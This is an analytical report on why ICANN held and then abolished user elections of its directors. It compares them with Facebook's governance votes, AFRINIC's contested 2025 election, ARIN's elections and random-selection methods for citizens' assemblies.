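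Despite the board's influence over nominations, the committee's nominees won three seats but lost both regions where critics of ICANN ran strong campaigns. In Europe its five nominees together won 28% of the vote. In North America three of its four nominees were the first candidates eliminated, and the fourth, Lessig, was himself an advocate for users. Some Europeans thought the committee's choices had helped the other candidates, who could present themselves as the democratic ones. Outside pressure had also led the board to drop indirect elections and the Election Committee to give up the 10% threshold.

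The board kept a more important power. It decided how many seats to put to a vote, so it could lose some of the contests without losing control. Five new directors could not outvote fourteen others, and only two of the five, Auerbach and Mueller-Maguhn, were outspoken critics. ClickZ predicted that they would be "a minority within a minority".

### Capture or campaigning

Members of the Japan ICANN Forum said afterwards that they had done nothing wrong. They had checked the election rules before starting and found nothing prohibiting their campaign. Until shortly before then, Japanese employers and unions had regularly told people how to vote in national elections, and few considered this unfair. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study noted that the practice struck Western observers in particular as inappropriate. By contrast, it described the successful North American campaigns as well organised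 and in the democratic tradition.

There is some double standard in criticising the mobilisation of voters, because every election campaign tries to turn out its own supporters. People also often vote for candidates from their own country when they know little else about them. Hardly anyone would have voted without mobilisation, so anyone who thinks 34,035 voters were too few cannot also object whenever somebody persuades people to register.

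Still, an email from an employer can put more pressure on voters than an article in *Der Spiegel*, because employees may wonder whether the boss will find out if they ignore it. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study describes instructions to staff but records no penalties for ignoring them, so the pressure may have been mild. But people voted online without supervision, and ICANN could not have guaranteed them privacy at an office computer. The ministry's involvement was also awkward because ICANN's founders had meant to keep governments out of its management.

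In this report, capture means control, and one director out of nineteen does not control ICANN. But a coalition from one country set out to fill the Asia-Pacific seat and succeeded, which comes close to capture of that seat, since it was supposed to represent a region that included China, India and Australia. The German case looks more like ordinary campaigning, because the publicity was open and voters had several serious candidates to choose from.

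ICANN made the Japanese drive more effective by withholding the membership list, which it did to protect privacy and to stop rich candidates from flooding members with email. Large employers could still email their staff, and popular websites could still reach their readers, but candidates without such backing, like Matsumoto, had no comparable way to reach voters. A rule meant to treat candidates equally therefore favoured those whose backers had their own lists. ICANN could have forwarded every candidate's messages to all members without revealing their addresses. It could also have banned employers from instructing their staff, although it had little power to enforce a ban.

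### The Carter Center's verdict

ICANN's rules provided for an independent panel of three to seven people to oversee the vote. The panel never operated, because too few qualified people could spare the time. Chuck Costello and a colleague from the Carter Center carried on as observers. They read the online exchanges between candidates and voters, and went to election.com's offices in New York to watch the count.

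Costello criticized registration most harshly, but he wrote that it, "though seriously flawed, nonetheless can be considered as valid" for establishing who could vote. He called the election as a whole experimental, and largely open, competitive and transparent. He gave weight to candidates and voters having accepted the results without serious complaint.

Costello had sat on the Election Committee, so he was partly assessing rules he had helped to write, and he acknowledges in his report that his committee work was not truly independent observation. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study reached a conclusion similar to his, calling the election a qualified success and finding no visible challenge to any of the five winners. Three of its contributors, Levin, Hofmann and Raúl Echeberría of Uruguay, had stood for the board and lost, which makes their acceptance of the result more convincing.

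Both verdicts were about whether this election produced legitimate winners. Costello explicitly left open whether such elections were the best way to represent users on ICANN's board.

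## Why ICANN ended the elections and what replaced them

ICANN never held a second election, and from the summer of 2000 its bylaws did not provide for one. In July, while people were still registering to vote, the board met in Yokohama and replaced the bylaws' article on membership with rules for a single election. The amendments, which appear in ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* (2000), provided for nine At Large directors only until the annual meeting of 2002, when the terms of the five elected directors would also end. In the meantime, ICANN would study the whole concept of an At Large membership.

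Under the 1998 bylaws, users would elect directors unless the board changed the rules, and Esther Dyson had promised that it would not. The change at Yokohama reversed this default, so users would elect no directors unless the board amended the bylaws again. An amendment needed the votes of two-thirds of the directors, so just over a third of them could now prevent elections, when previously they could have blocked an amendment to end them.

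The people who had registered could do little about this because, under the new article, they were not "members" as defined by California corporate law. Membership would have given them a vote on some changes to their own rights.

### Two plans for a second election

Both main studies that followed recommended more elections. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study, which reported in August 2001, proposed that users elect at least as many directors as the supporting organisations chose, then nine. With nine of the nineteen seats, the users' directors could block any bylaw change that they all opposed. Each region would elect one director, and all members would elect the rest in a worldwide ballot. The study also proposed a secretariat and an elected council, because many members had been disappointed to have nothing to do after voting.

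The board's own inquiry, the ICANN At-Large Study Committee, reported in November. Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, chaired it, and Dyson and Chuck Costello were members. The committee divided ICANN's stakeholders into developers, providers and users, and proposed giving each group a third of the board's seats. Users would elect six directors from six regions, since the committee wanted to split Asia-Pacific in two. Only individuals who held a domain name and paid a membership fee would be able to vote. Domain name buyers have usually left a payment record with a registrar, which is better evidence of identity than a free email account. The fee would help pay for the elections.

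With six of the nineteen seats instead of nine, the users' directors could not block a change to the bylaws, because the other thirteen directors would be just enough to pass one. The committee knew some people feared that the others would use this power to abolish the users' seats. It thought such a sharp division unlikely, but recommended that once the new system was running, major changes should need a larger majority and the support of the users' directors.

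The two groups also disagreed about who owned domain names. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study cited a VeriSign estimate that commercially oriented organisations held over 80% of registrations in the main international domains. The committee believed that the overwhelming majority of holders were individuals or firms with fewer than ten employees. Both could have been right, since a self-employed plumber with a website is both a commercial holder and a very small firm. But even an electorate of tens of millions of people who ran websites and were willing to pay a fee would have been a poor cross-section of internet users.

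### Lynn's case against elections

The board accepted the committee's report only as a basis for further discussion. Three months later Stuart Lynn, who had been ICANN's president for about a year, gave the directors a very different plan in the *President's Report* (2002).

Lynn believed ICANN was failing because organisations it needed were not taking part. Most of the 243 country-code registries and most root server operators had no agreement with it, and few governments paid it much attention. He also thought ICANN needed three to five times its existing budget. He called the long argument about the At-Large membership the "single largest distraction" from these problems, and concluded that elections by "a self-selected pool of unknown voters" were "fatally flawed".

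Lynn proposed a board of fifteen trustees. Governments would choose five, though not from their own policymaking officials, and a nominating committee would choose another five. The remaining five would be ICANN's chief executive and the heads of its policy and technical bodies. Lynn still called the first ten trustees "At Large", but users would elect none of them. He also wanted an organisation for individual users that would reach out to the public and bring new ideas into ICANN.

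### The votes in Accra and Shanghai

The board debated the elections in Accra on 14 March 2002. According to the live captions that ICANN (2002) published, the board passed a resolution calling for "informed participation" by users through local organisations, in which the directors said they were not persuaded that global elections were the best way to achieve it. Fourteen directors voted for the resolution, two abstained and only Karl Auerbach voted against. Jonathan Cohen, who supported it, pointed out that a later board could reconsider.

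An earlier vote that morning is more revealing. The board rejected, by twelve votes to five, Andy Mueller-Maguhn's motion to require that the reform plan include some mechanism for the "election or selection" of new At-Large directors. The motion would have let the board avoid elections altogether, as long as somebody chose directors to represent users. Cohen argued against constraining the reform committee, and thought it "extremely unlikely" that users would have no representation on the board by the autumn.

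ICANN still had time to hold another election. Lynn told the meeting that his staff had done enough contingency planning to hold one if the board wanted it.

The board made the final decision in Shanghai on 31 October 2002, adopting new bylaws by fifteen votes to three, with twelve needed to pass. ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes* (2002) name the three opponents as Auerbach, Mueller-Maguhn and Robert Blokzijl, who objected mainly because ICANN had not settled its relations with the regional address registries. The other three elected directors, Masanobu Katoh, Nii Quaynor and Ivan Moura Campos, voted in favour. The board's nominating committee had put all three on the 2000 ballot, whereas Auerbach and Mueller-Maguhn had reached it by collecting endorsements.

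Rob Courtney of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Reuters that the public had gone from nine seats to zero (Sullivan, *ICANN approves controversial reform plan*). The new bylaws took effect on 15 December (ICANN, *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers*, 2002).

### How the official reasons hold up

The Accra resolution described the voters as an "easily captureable pool of self-selected and largely unverifiable voters". The concern about verification was fair, because the PINs ICANN sent by post had never shown that each member was a different person. But the At-Large Study Committee had designed its scheme to reduce this problem, while admitting that the scheme would not eliminate it. The board thanked the committee for the effort and said it was still concerned, but did not set a standard that a better scheme could meet.

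The fear of capture also had some basis, since Japanese companies and a ministry had organised behind one candidate in 2000. Alejandro Pisanty, a Mexican director, compared such drives to the way his country's long-ruling party used to truck villagers to the polls. But the board did not hold other seats to the same standard. Lynn's report called the existing policy process, which ran through the supporting organisations, "too exposed to capture by special interests", yet the new bylaws still let those organisations choose six of the fifteen directors. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study had also warned that capture gets easier as the selecting group gets smaller, which is a problem for any nominating committee.

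Cost was a serious objection to elections in February 2002 but a weak one by October. An American foundation had paid for the first election, and ICANN was short of money. By the autumn, the Committee on ICANN Evolution and Reform's *Final Implementation Report and Recommendations* (2002) described funding as the easiest problem to solve. ICANN was then collecting about 13 cents for each domain name, and the committee thought that 17 cents would cover its running costs after the reform. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study had calculated that a $1 million membership programme, with more than three times as many members as in 2000, would cost less than four cents per .com name, which ICANN could have afforded on top of the reform.

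Several directors argued that ICANN had a narrow technical mission and that voters are bad at choosing technicians. Moura Campos said that nobody would elect the pilot of an aeroplane. Auerbach replied that ICANN was choosing the colour of the cabin carpet, which he regarded as a matter of policy. Moura Campos had already conceded much of this when he pointed out that adding a new domain to the root takes about twelve seconds, but the consequences of deciding who gets it are enormous.

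Outside studies supported Auerbach on this point. The Markle Foundation's *Statement On ICANN Studies* (2001) welcomed two reports that found ICANN could no longer be described as a technical body that made no policy. The Centre for Global Studies' *Enhancing Legitimacy in the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2002) concluded that ICANN had broadened its powers beyond technical management. Markle had paid for some of this research, including the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, so these sources were not wholly independent of each other. The reformers also loosened the limits on ICANN's mission while invoking them. An earlier draft of the mission statement had confined ICANN to policymaking "necessary" to its technical work, but the final version allowed any policymaking "reasonably and appropriately related" to it.

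The best of the official reasons was that no global electorate existed. Amadeu Abril i Abril, a director who had never liked online elections, argued that a democracy starts with citizens and then holds elections, whereas ICANN had invented an electorate in order to hold one. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study answered that ICANN does not "raise armies or jail people", so letting anybody join who wanted to was enough. Open membership is a reasonable way to run an association of interested people, but it is hard to say that directors elected this way speak for everybody else. Pisanty doubted how interested even the activists were, noting that two-thirds of the audience left the public forum in Accra when it moved on from elections to the rules for expired domain names.

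However, the lack of a global electorate is an argument against anyone's claim to represent the world's internet users, whether they were elected or appointed by a committee, so it is not a reason to prefer the committee.

Lynn called governments the "best legitimated representatives of their populations" and thought that trustees chosen by governments would be more accountable to the public than those chosen by a few thousand volunteers. This is plausible for a country with fair elections, but many governments had never faced a fair election. His proposal to let governments fill five seats also fits badly with the fear of national capture.

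The reform did not follow his argument. Under the new bylaws, governments would choose no directors and have only a non-voting liaison on the board. ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee had also been offered a vote on the new nominating committee, but it asked for a non-voting seat instead. Auerbach (2002) wrote in *Diary* that the governments' sessions at the Shanghai meeting went on in a world apart from the rest of ICANN. The argument that governments could speak for the public had helped to discredit elections, but governments did not take over the users' seats.

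### Whether the board wanted to remove a check

Critics believed the purpose of the reform was to get rid of dissenting directors, according to CRN's *Internet Regulatory Body Adopts Governance Changes*. Hans Klein, a political scientist who campaigned for user elections, made a fuller version of this argument in the summer before the Shanghai vote.

Klein (2002), in *Creating the Illusion of Legitimacy*, described a pattern in which ICANN set up a committee, disliked its answer and set up another with fewer difficult members. According to Klein, when reformers won seats on the board, its business moved to an executive committee that excluded them. When the At-Large Study Committee supported elections, the board rejected its advice, and ICANN's former chair then launched a new group to organise the users. Klein had a grievance, because he belonged to that group and said a member of ICANN's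 staff had vetoed language in favour of elections. Costello also criticised management, telling a public forum in Accra that it was planning "a palace coup d'etat from within ICANN".

Auerbach's lawsuit is more solid evidence of friction between management and an elected director. For more than a year he had asked to inspect ICANN's corporate records, but management would let him do so only on conditions he refused. In March 2002 he sued in a Californian court. State law gives directors a strong right to inspect the records of the organisations they govern, and in July the judge ruled in his favour. The case shows that one director can be a useful check even if he loses nearly every vote, because he can demand documents that ordinary internet users have no right to see.

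The suit does not prove that ICANN abolished elections to get rid of Auerbach. Lynn had published his plan several weeks before Auerbach went to court. More importantly, the board had stopped providing for future elections in July 2000, before anyone knew who would win. Abril i Abril also had doubts before the result was known. Auerbach and Mueller-Maguhn had only two of the board's nineteen votes, so they could not have blocked its decisions.

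In practice, it is also hard to tell making an organization more efficient from removing dissent. CRN reported that Lynn and others blamed the elections for debates that held up ICANN's main work. A director who keeps asking about the budget slows a meeting down, but this could be obstruction or oversight, depending partly on how good the questions are.

On balance, the official reasons explain why ICANN did not repeat the 2000 election in the same form, but not why users lost every voting seat. The board could have tried the six seats the study committee proposed, or two or three, or let organised user groups appoint directors. It even rejected Mueller-Maguhn's amendment, which did not require an election. A wish to avoid an independent check explains this better, but that wish seems to have existed before the two dissidents arrived and to have gone beyond dislike of them.

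### Palfrey and Klein on what failed

John Palfrey, then executive director of a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, thought ICANN had failed at more than elections. In *The End of the Experiment* (2004), he argued that it had tried to earn legitimacy by being open to public comment and, when that did not work, by holding an election.

To test the first part, Palfrey compared comments on ICANN's website with what the board then did. In 2000 the board chose seven of 47 applicants for new top-level domains, with no clear relation to public support. The winning bid for .biz had more negative comments than positive ones, while .geo lost despite meeting the basic requirements and having mostly favourable comments. In August 2002 the board approved VeriSign's proposed waiting list for domain names, despite overwhelming opposition from commenters. Commenters also opposed Lynn's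 reforms almost unanimously.

This evidence has limits, some of which Palfrey acknowledges. The online forums were among the least important ways to influence ICANN, and he studied them partly because comments are easy to count. Commenters are self-selected, as the voters of 2000 were, and nobody checks whether they are real people. A board that followed the majority of comments would be easier to capture than one with elected members. Palfrey's figures are better evidence that ICANN encouraged people to expect influence they did not have.

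He was just as critical of the election. It had made ICANN a "semidemocracy", his word for a body whose voters choose some of the directors but too few to decide anything. ICANN therefore took on the expense of elections and the risk of capture without gaining the authority of a democratic body. He thought the technical faults in registration and voting were too minor to show that global online elections could not work. He believed that people hoping to prove something about democracy on the internet had picked the wrong institution, because ICANN's technical mandate was too narrow to involve the general public.

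A year after the vote, Klein (2001) had drawn the opposite lesson in *The feasibility of global democracy*. He compared the election with claims that democracy could not work on a global scale, and found that it had worked well enough to deserve investment.

Palfrey and Klein disagree more about what ICANN should have done next than about what happened. Both accept that a worldwide vote is possible. Palfrey saw a minority of elected directors as a half-measure that could not make ICANN legitimate, while Klein saw it as a first attempt that ICANN should improve. Palfrey's data give Klein some support. If a board can ignore thousands of comments, users have more reason to want directors with votes, who can at least speak at board meetings and put their objections on the record. The disagreement then depends on whether ICANN's work is mostly technical, and the evidence on that question favours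 Klein.

In Accra, Auerbach, one of ICANN's critics, predicted that it would cease to exist within 18 to 24 months if it removed true public participation. More than two decades later, ICANN still runs the domain name system. This shows that it could keep the cooperation of registries and governments without an elected board. It is weaker evidence that users accept ICANN's right to decide, since a user who objects has no practical alternative to the root that everybody else uses.

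### Committees in place of voters

Under the system that replaced the elections, a Nominating Committee chose eight of the fifteen voting directors. Three supporting organisations chose two directors each, and ICANN's president held the last seat. The Committee on ICANN Evolution and Reform wanted the Nominating Committee to include delegates from businesses, registries, technical groups and civil society.

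Users got the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which could advise ICANN on any policy that affected them. It could also send a liaison to the board, who could speak but not vote. The ALAC would eventually choose five of the Nominating Committee's delegates, just over a quarter of the total. They could promote a candidate, but the other delegates could outvote them. Users also had no way to punish a director who ignored them. Only a vote of three-quarters of all the directors could remove one, and the Nominating Committee decided whether to give a director another term.

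The new system solved some of the old problems. ICANN no longer had to post letters around the world or worry about fictitious voters, and a company could not win a seat by emailing its staff. Nominators could look for particular skills and a balance of regions, which voters in separate elections cannot coordinate to achieve. But a few dozen committee members now made choices that 34,035 people had made before.

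The ALAC is built on local organisations, such as consumer groups and national internet societies, which belong to five regional bodies. The At-Large Study Committee thought that users would take part more steadily if they had an organisation between elections, and ICANN adopted this idea without the elections. The regional bodies choose ten of the ALAC's fifteen members, and the Nominating Committee, which the ALAC helps to appoint, chooses the other five.

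Complaints about legitimacy continued. About ten years after ICANN's founding, Milton Mueller of Syracuse University wrote, with Klein's agreement, that ICANN typically responded to them by creating more opportunities for public comment and review. Mueller also thought that its perceived legitimacy was improving. In 2010 ICANN went further and gave the At-Large community one voting director. The fifteen members of the ALAC and the chairs of the five regional bodies choose this director. That makes twenty voters, compared with 130 in Africa, the smallest region in the 2000 election.

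### The Empowered Community

The US government gave up its remaining supervision of the domain name system in 2016. Until then it could, in theory, have given ICANN's work to somebody else. Many people wanted another check on the board before that one disappeared, and the result was the Empowered Community.

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) define the Empowered Community as a legal association with five participants: the ALAC, the Governmental Advisory Committee and the three supporting organisations for addresses, country-code domains and generic domains such as .com. It formally appoints ICANN's directors but must accept the nominating bodies' choices. It can also dismiss directors, reject budgets and strategic plans, and veto changes to the bylaws. Changes to the most basic bylaws require its approval. Because it is a legal entity, it can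 enforce these rights in court, which the At-Large members of 2000 could not do.

To dismiss a director whom the Nominating Committee chose, three of the five participants must support the move and no more than one may object. To reject a budget or dismiss the entire board, four must support it. The ALAC can therefore start a challenge but needs allies to win one, except when it wants to remove the director whom the At-Large community chose. It also cannot block the other participants by objecting alone.

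Users therefore have more power than they did in 2003, when they had no voting director and no means of overruling the board, but much less than the 1998 bylaws promised. Nine elected directors could have blocked a change to the bylaws on their own, whereas today's users have one of sixteen directors and one of five places in the Empowered Community. An individual who wants to influence ICANN can join a local organisation or one of the regional bodies, work on policy and perhaps become one of the twenty electors. This suits people prepared to spend years on domain names. For everyone else, the main way to take part is to submit a public comment.

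## Other online votes by platforms and internet registries

Nine years after ICANN's election, Facebook let its users vote on the site's rules. Unlike ICANN, Facebook already had an account for every voter and could contact them all without posting letters. AFRINIC, which allocates internet addresses in Africa, had a different advantage because its voters were organisations that already paid it fees. Both votes still ran into problems similar to ICANN's.

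### Facebook's 30% rule

Facebook introduced voting in February 2009, after users protested against a change to its terms of use. Facebook (2009) announced that users would comment on new terms for about a month and then vote. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of active registered users took part, and would otherwise be advisory. Only people who were active users on 25 February, the day before the announcement, could vote, so nobody could open new accounts to swing the result. Later changes to the terms would also go to a vote if more than 7,000 people commented on them. The company kept decisions about its products out of the scheme.

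Facebook held three votes.

| Vote | Users | Votes needed to bind | Votes cast | Share of users | Voters' choice | Facebook's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 200 million | 60 million | Over 600,000 | 0.3% | 74% for the new terms | Adopted the new terms |
| June 2012 | Over 900 million | 270 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for the old terms | Adopted the new terms |
| December 2012 | Over 1 billion | 300 million | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% for the old terms | Adopted the new terms |

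The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) put turnout at 0.32% when the first vote closed. Facebook treated the result as valid anyway. According to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*, Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said the company would consider lowering the turnout threshold. It was still 30% three years later.

In June 2012 the voters rejected Facebook's proposals, and this time the company relied on the turnout threshold. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* includes Facebook's explanation that a vote with turnout below 30% was only advisory. The December proposals included abolishing the votes. Schrage (2012) announced in *Our Site Governance Vote* that Facebook would adopt them, although 589,141 people had voted to keep the existing terms. ABC News reported the end of the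 scheme in *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012).

Facebook broke none of its own rules, but it got the terms it wanted all three times, waiving the turnout threshold when voters agreed with it and applying it when they didn't. Researchers quoted in ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* called the first vote, in 2009, "democracy theatre" meant to ward off criticism. They were guessing at Facebook's motives, but the 2012 votes were consistent with that guess. Users had a little more influence through comments. Schrage, a Facebook vice president, said that comments and talks with regulators had led the company to clarify its proposals on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliates.

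### What 30% of a billion people means

For the result to count, Facebook's users would have had to cast 300 million votes in the seven days the December vote was open. That is close to one vote for every person then living in the United States, and almost 450 times as many as they cast.

The number of votes required also rose from 60 million to 300 million as the service grew, while about as many people voted in December 2012 as in 2009. Even a 1% threshold would have required 10 million votes, 15 times what Facebook got.

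The rule even gave the company's supporters a reason not to vote. The 79,731 people who backed the December proposals brought turnout slightly closer to the level at which their side would have lost. Opponents had little reason to vote either, because they could see from the running tally that the target was out of reach. The rule therefore probably caused some of the low turnout, which is poor evidence that users did not care. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*, objected that both the threshold and the one-week voting period were hard standards to meet. Users also had to compare long policy documents, which is more work than choosing between candidates.

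There was still a good reason for a threshold. Without one, 334,437 people could have set the terms for a billion in December 2012, and a well-run campaign might have found that many. But if a threshold is too high for any faction to reach, other voters can't reach it either.

Facebook could have counted turnout only among people who had signed up to vote. ICANN in effect did this when it announced that close to 45% of its activated members had voted. A 30% threshold would have been easy to meet on that basis, but a few thousand enthusiasts could then have bound everyone who had never signed up. Counting turnout this way makes a vote easier to validate without making the voters more representative.

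### Powers of attorney at AFRINIC

AFRINIC, the African Network Information Centre, is one of five regional registries that allocate IP addresses. It has about 2,400 members, mostly network operators. For years its elections attracted little interest. Barrett (2019), in *Board and Governnce Committee election results*, reported 189 valid votes in the board election, 130 of them cast online.

The elections later became very important to one member, Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles. It holds 6,291,456 addresses from AFRINIC, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*. Even at $10 each, they would be worth about $63 million. AFRINIC tried to take them back in 2021, but Cloud Innovation obtained a court order to stop it. More lawsuits followed, and AFRINIC was left without a working board. By 2025, a receiver appointed by a court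 in Mauritius was running the registry and organising an election to restore the board.

Before the main day of voting, an association of Tanzanian internet providers won an injunction that delayed AFRINIC's election, in a dispute over the voting rights of members who had joined after September 2023 (Internet Governance Project, *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil*, 2025). ICANN, which had given up its own elections in 2002, also went to court to demand a fair election at AFRINIC.

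Members could vote online or, on 23 June, in person. AFRINIC's bylaws let one person carry proxies for at most five other members, but for this election the organisers weakened this limit by also accepting powers of attorney, with no cap on how many one person could hold. In a letter to the receiver, *Concerning Allegations Regarding AFRINIC's Board of Directors' Election*, ICANN's president Lindqvist (2025) described reports of people arriving with large numbers of these documents. Some members alleged that they had never authorised the documents used in their names.

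South Africa's association of internet providers, ISPA (2025), put the total at more than 800. It also described a representative who came to vote for a member and learned that someone else had already voted for that member. The nomination committee suspended voting that afternoon. Two days later, according to ISPA's *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025), the receiver said that counting had continued, then annulled the election the same evening. His notice to members, AFRINIC's *Annulation of the 2025 Board Election Process* (2025), cited possible irregularities in voter documentation.

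The extent of the fraud remains unclear. The receiver reported finding one forged power of attorney. Lindqvist wrote back on 3 July that several other members had raised the same concern, and asked for the full findings of the investigation. Both accusers had an interest in the dispute, since ISPA was backing candidates and ICANN had taken the receiver to court. The evidence supports at least one forgery, but it does not show that most of the 800 documents were false.

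The rule was dangerous even if every document was genuine, because without a limit one person could have cast all 800 votes and chosen the board. Those votes would have represented a third of the membership and more than four times the total turnout in 2019. Under the limit of five per person, casting them would have required 160 people in the room.

### The rerun and its aftermath

The court gave the receiver until 30 September to hold another election. This one ran entirely online, from 10 to 12 September, on a platform from the American company Voatz. AFRINIC's *Election Guidelines* (2025) banned proxies and powers of attorney. Each member had to name one voter in a letter signed by a director or someone else with authority. The voter needed an email address at the member's domain and had to supply an identity document and pass a facial recognition check. Mauritius's Electoral Commissioner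 supervised the vote under a judge's order, as AFRINIC later told its members.

These checks went much further than ICANN's letters, and they were practical because AFRINIC had so few voters. AFRINIC's *Final Voters Register* (2025) lists 580 names, only about 24% of all members but three times the number who voted in 2019. AFRINIC's new board later called the turnout "unprecedentedly high", so the face scans and paperwork do not seem to have kept participation below its old level. The long public fight had probably made more members care who won.

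Under an earlier court order, members who had not completed their paperwork before 19 September 2023 still could not vote. A cut-off like this stops anyone from creating members to win an election, but it also excluded newer operators who had joined honestly and paid their fees. The Tanzanian providers had gone to court over this exclusion.

All eight winners were on the list that ISPA had recommended. Six seats were reserved for candidates from particular regions, but every member voted for every seat, and the candidate with the most votes won. The largest organised bloc could therefore easily win all eight, whereas ICANN's voters had chosen only their own region's director. The sweep looks like successful campaigning, because ISPA published its list and the checks made it hard to vote in another member's name. The results would have looked much the same if a less public-spirited group had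 organised it.

The new board did not end the dispute. In March 2026 AFRINIC told members that Cloud Innovation was asking the courts to invalidate the directors' appointment and was opposing the receiver's request to step down. This is AFRINIC's own account, but Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* (2026) reported that the board needed the receiver's consent in August to appoint a chief executive. Cloud Innovation had meanwhile petitioned to have AFRINIC wound up, and CircleID's sources expect that case to return to court in February 2027.

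The parties disagree about who AFRINIC's legal members are. A court ordered in June 2025 that Cloud Innovation be added to AFRINIC's register of members, according to *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register after court* (Nkosi, 2026). AFRINIC points to a ruling eight days later that described Cloud Innovation only as a "resource member", meaning a holder of addresses. The distinction matters because company law gives registered members the power to appoint directors. More than a year after the election, who was entitled to hold it is still unresolved.

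### Why some votes last

ARIN, the internet registry for the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean, holds elections every year without this kind of controversy. In 2025 its members voted online for eight days. ARIN (2025) reported that more than 5% of eligible members had voted, which was enough to make the result valid. At Facebook in 2012, 5% of users would have been 50 million people. ARIN's president, elections officer and general counsel confirmed the count, so the organisation largely checked its own election, and its members seem content with that.

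Members of ARIN and AFRINIC have a lasting interest in how their registry is run. A network operator has a contract with its registry, pays it every year, can't easily do business without its addresses, and has staff whose job includes reading its emails. Facebook's electorate was better defined than ICANN's in that the company had a complete list of its users, but an account cost nothing and created no lasting interest in how the company was run.

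High stakes raise turnout, but they also give people more reason to cheat. ICANN's election may have been safe mainly because so few people cared about it. AFRINIC's elections were quiet until millions of addresses depended on who controlled the registry, and then somebody forged at least one document. Any vote on frontier AI that could bind a company would involve far more money than AFRINIC's did, so its organisers would have to plan for problems like AFRINIC's from the start.

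The votes also differ in what happens after the count. At ARIN the winners join the board, and no separate sponsor decides whether to take the members' advice. Facebook's managers could make that decision unless 300 million people voted. ICANN seated its five winners but had already removed the rule that would have let users elect their successors. AFRINIC has a board because courts set a deadline and had an outside official supervise the vote, though the same courts are now hearing the case against the board.

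An AI company that asked its users to vote on its policies would be in much the same position as Facebook. It could instead copy the registries and give votes to the businesses that pay for its models. Those businesses would be easier to identify than users and more likely to take part, but they would have a strong interest in cheap, capable models and a weaker interest in limiting the risks to everybody else. The registries also exclude people who rely on them. Most internet users in Africa depend on AFRINIC's addresses but have no vote there.

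## Random selection and deliberative polling

ICANN, Facebook and AFRINIC counted the votes of whoever turned up. In a lottery, the organisers pick people at random and then try to persuade them to take part. A company gains almost nothing by emailing its whole staff, as Japanese companies did in 2000, because it cannot add them to the randomly drawn list. A lottery also doesn't need a turnout target like Facebook's 300 million votes, since a few hundred randomly chosen people can represent a billion.

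### How a few hundred people can be enough

A random sample rarely matches the population exactly. If 50% of a country supports a proposal, a sample might show 47% or 54% just by luck. Pollsters express the likely size of this error as a margin of error, which at the usual 95% level of confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

$n$ is the number of people in the sample and $p$ is the share who give a particular answer. If pollsters drew many samples, about 95 in 100 would give a result within this distance of the true figure. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split, so pollsters usually quote it for $p = 0.5$. That margin is about 10 percentage points for 100 people and about 4.4 for 500. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

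Population size hardly affects the margin of error unless the sample is a large part of the population. A random sample of 500 is therefore about as accurate for a billion Facebook users as for a town of 50,000. Results for small groups within the sample are much less accurate. If only 50 of the 500 people are under 25, the margin of error for young people is about 14 points.

The formula covers only the luck of a random draw, so it does not apply to ICANN's self-selected voters.

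### Two draws instead of one

Organisers cannot force people to attend, so they usually hold two lotteries. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes both. Organisers first invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. They then draw the panel from this pool, within quotas for traits such as age, sex and education. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, for example. Citizens' assemblies, which write joint recommendations, generally recruit in this way.

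Usually only 2–5% of people invited by lottery accept. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that runs such lotteries, wrote to 30,000 households with about 60,000 eligible members. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that 1,715 people volunteered for the 110 seats. That is an acceptance rate of 2.9%, so random selection has its own problem of low participation.

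The first draw also needs a list of everyone. In Germany the population registers are local, so organisers have to choose towns before they choose people. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) develops methods for deciding how many letters each town should get, and tests them on data from a national assembly on nutrition. No register covers the world's internet users, so a global lottery would start with the same problem ICANN had.

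Some people drop out after the second draw. Months often pass before a panel meets, and *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) warns that dropouts during the wait can undo the panel's balance. A long-running panel on energy use in Manchester had to recruit seven replacements partway through, according to *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026).

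### Sharing out the seats

Quotas give some volunteers a better chance of being chosen than others. Suppose a pool has 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, and a panel of ten needs five of each. Each graduate has about a 6% chance of a seat, and each non-graduate has a 25% chance. Real panels have quotas for several traits at once, and just finding a group that meets them all can be a hard computing problem.

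Older programs filled the panel one person at a time, choosing at random among volunteers whose selection seemed unlikely to break a quota later. This generally produced a panel that met the quotas, but the programs didn't control each volunteer's chance of being chosen. Flanigan and colleagues tested the Sortition Foundation's old program on data from ten real panels. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%, but the volunteer least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.03%. The program rarely chose people with many over-represented traits.

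The researchers' own program, LEXIMIN, works with whole panels. It starts with a few that meet every quota and assigns each a probability, so that the volunteer least likely to be chosen has the best possible chance. It then adds other valid panels that would raise that chance, recalculating each time, until no further panel would help. It breaks ties by maximizing the chance of the second-least-likely volunteer, and so on. It then draws one panel at random using the final probabilities. In the pool of 1,727, the lowest chance rose to 2.6%.

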